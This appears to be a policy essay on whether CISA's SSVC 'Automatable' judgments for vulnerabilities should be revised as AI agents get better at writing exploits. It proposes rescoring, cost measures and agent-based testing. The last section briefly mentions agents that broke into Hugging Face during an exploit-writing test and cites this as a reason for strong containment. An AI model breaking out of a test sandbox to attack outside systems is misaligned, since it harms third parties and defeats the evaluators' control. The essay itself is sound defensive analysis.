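Tenable's figure shows that an organisation that patches only automatable flaws will miss most of the exploited ones. In its table, CISA avoids this mistake by giving every KEV flaw a deadline of at most 14 days. Tenable also concludes that most real attacks are targeted rather than mass-automated, but the figure doesn't quite show that, because the Automatable answer is about the flaw, not the attacks on it. Attackers may have automated attacks on some of the exploited flaws even though CISA's analysts had judged that implausible.

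### Leaving the answers alone

Spring and colleagues treated a flaw's usefulness to attackers as mostly static. Under that view, Automatable is a lasting property of the flaw, and agencies can plan around it. But some answers go out of date. If Automatable is wrongly marked "no", an agency can get 14 days instead of three to fix a flaw on an exposed machine, or can leave a flaw on an internal machine until the next upgrade. A fixed answer also fits poorly with CERT/CC's own guidance, which bases the answer on what is plausible at the time of the analysis.

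A better argument for keeping the question as it is starts from the small decision table that CERT/CC's *SSVC* recommends, ideally with two to seven inputs and two to five values for each. Managers who don't understand the difference between severity scores of 7.6 and 5.9 can understand that a flaw met three stated conditions. If they dislike the result, they can change the outcome for that row or add a condition. People remain responsible for the rules, but machines may do everything else. For example, a language model may read the data and pick the values.

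This is an argument for simple questions, but the answers can still change often. It also suggests when to drop a question. CERT/CC wants each input to add information that the others don't, and Automatable would no longer do that if the answer were yes for nearly every flaw.

CISA could also keep the answers as they are and change the deadlines. For example, it could replace "next upgrade" with 120 days without reviewing any flaws. That would be quick and easy to explain, but agencies would spend effort on many flaws that AI agents don't make more dangerous.

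### Dating the answers and revising them

CISA already dates every answer. It would also need to define what triggers a review, such as a published exploit or a new kind of agent. A recent flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product companies use to manage remote access, shows how much can change after publication. According to ComplianceHub, Citrix patched it on 30 June and described it as a memory error that caused instability. On 14 August, researchers at watchTowr showed that it let attackers run code without logging in, and attacks soon followed. ComplianceHub argues that organisations should treat initial descriptions of severity as provisional.

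If an analyst had answered "partial" and "no" based on Citrix's description, the directive's table would have set a deadline of 29 August for an exposed machine, but attackers were using the flaw before then. This example is about impact more than automation, and people did the research, but an agent that turns a crash into a working exploit would make the old answers wrong in the same way.

Reviewing the roughly 154,000 CVEs with CISA's answers by hand would take one person about seven years at five minutes each. VulnCheck already generates answers automatically as information arrives. A language model could review all 154,000 for about $340 at the price per query that Al Haddad and colleagues paid, but the best of the older models they tried were not accurate enough to set deadlines unsupervised.

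CISA could reduce the rescoring work by recording why each vulnerability was marked as not automatable. When agents get better at adapting exploits, analysts would then review only the vulnerabilities marked that way because exploiting them takes human direction, and skip those that attackers can't reach. Four short codes would be enough to record the reasons, and the decision table would stay the same.

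Revising an answer also causes the same deadline problem as a late KEV listing. If CISA changes an answer from no to yes ten days into a 14-day deadline, the new three-day limit has already passed. CISA would need to count the three days from the date of the change.

### Measuring cost instead

A yes covers both an exploit that runs unchanged everywhere and one that an agent has to rework for each victim. A measure of cost could separate them. Let W be the cost of writing the exploit, n the number of targets, a the cost of attacking each one, and s the share of attacks that succeed. The cost per successful break-in is

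(W + na) / (ns).

This example assumes that W is $1,400, about what Mythos Preview's runs cost for each V8 flaw it exploited, and that half of the attacks on 20,000 firms succeed. If the finished exploit for one flaw runs unchanged for a cent per firm, each break-in costs 16 cents. If a second flaw requires an agent to spend $35 on each firm, each break-in costs about $70. Both flaws are automatable, but a criminal who earns $20 per victim would exploit only the first.

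No one seems to have formally proposed such a measure for SSVC. Tenable promotes a related commercial alternative, a score that accounts for whether working exploit code exists, whether attacks have happened at scale, and how easy the flaw is to reach. Evaluators already publish the cost of exploits, and several also publish the time, so the data for such a measure exist for old flaws.

However, prices go out of date even faster than yes-or-no answers because they depend on the model, the scaffold and the budget. An attacker using stolen computing power also pays almost nothing. An exact price would be hard to turn into a deadline, too. A compromise would be to give Automatable three values: attackers can't automate the attack, they can with an agent working on each target, or they can with one finished exploit. The directive's table would grow from 16 rows to 24, which is still small enough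 for people to read, but CISA would have to decide how much the middle value should count.

### Running agents on every new CVE

The most direct way to find out whether an agent can exploit a flaw is to let one try, much as Brumley and colleagues proposed for vendors in 2008. Cost is no longer a serious obstacle. CIRCL counts 7,961 CVE records from the Linux project in 180 days. GPT-5.5 costs $35 per *ExploitGym* task, so at that rate one attempt at each record would cost about $280,000.

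A working exploit would be strong evidence about the steps the agent carried out, but one failed attempt would be a poor reason to answer no, because the agent may have run out of time or needed a better scaffold. An agency that took every failure as a no would defer flaws that more patient attackers could exploit. Testers also often can't obtain closed-source products such as Larkpost. Even a successful run would usually leave reconnaissance and delivery to the analyst.

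The programme would also accumulate working exploits for flaws that most organisations had not yet patched. These could leak, as the NSA's EternalBlue exploit did before it was used in the WannaCry attack. Even without a leak, attackers would learn from a public change from no to yes soon after a test that somebody had succeeded, and fast attackers might act on that hint before slow defenders did.

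Testing fewer flaws would reduce these risks. Agents could attempt only the flaws where the answer is "no" because exploitation needs human direction or is unreliable, and where a "yes" would shorten a deadline. The tests would still need strong containment, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of exploit writing. New kernel flaws need particular care because the machines running the test may have them too. Testers would have to patch their own systems before giving an agent such a flaw.
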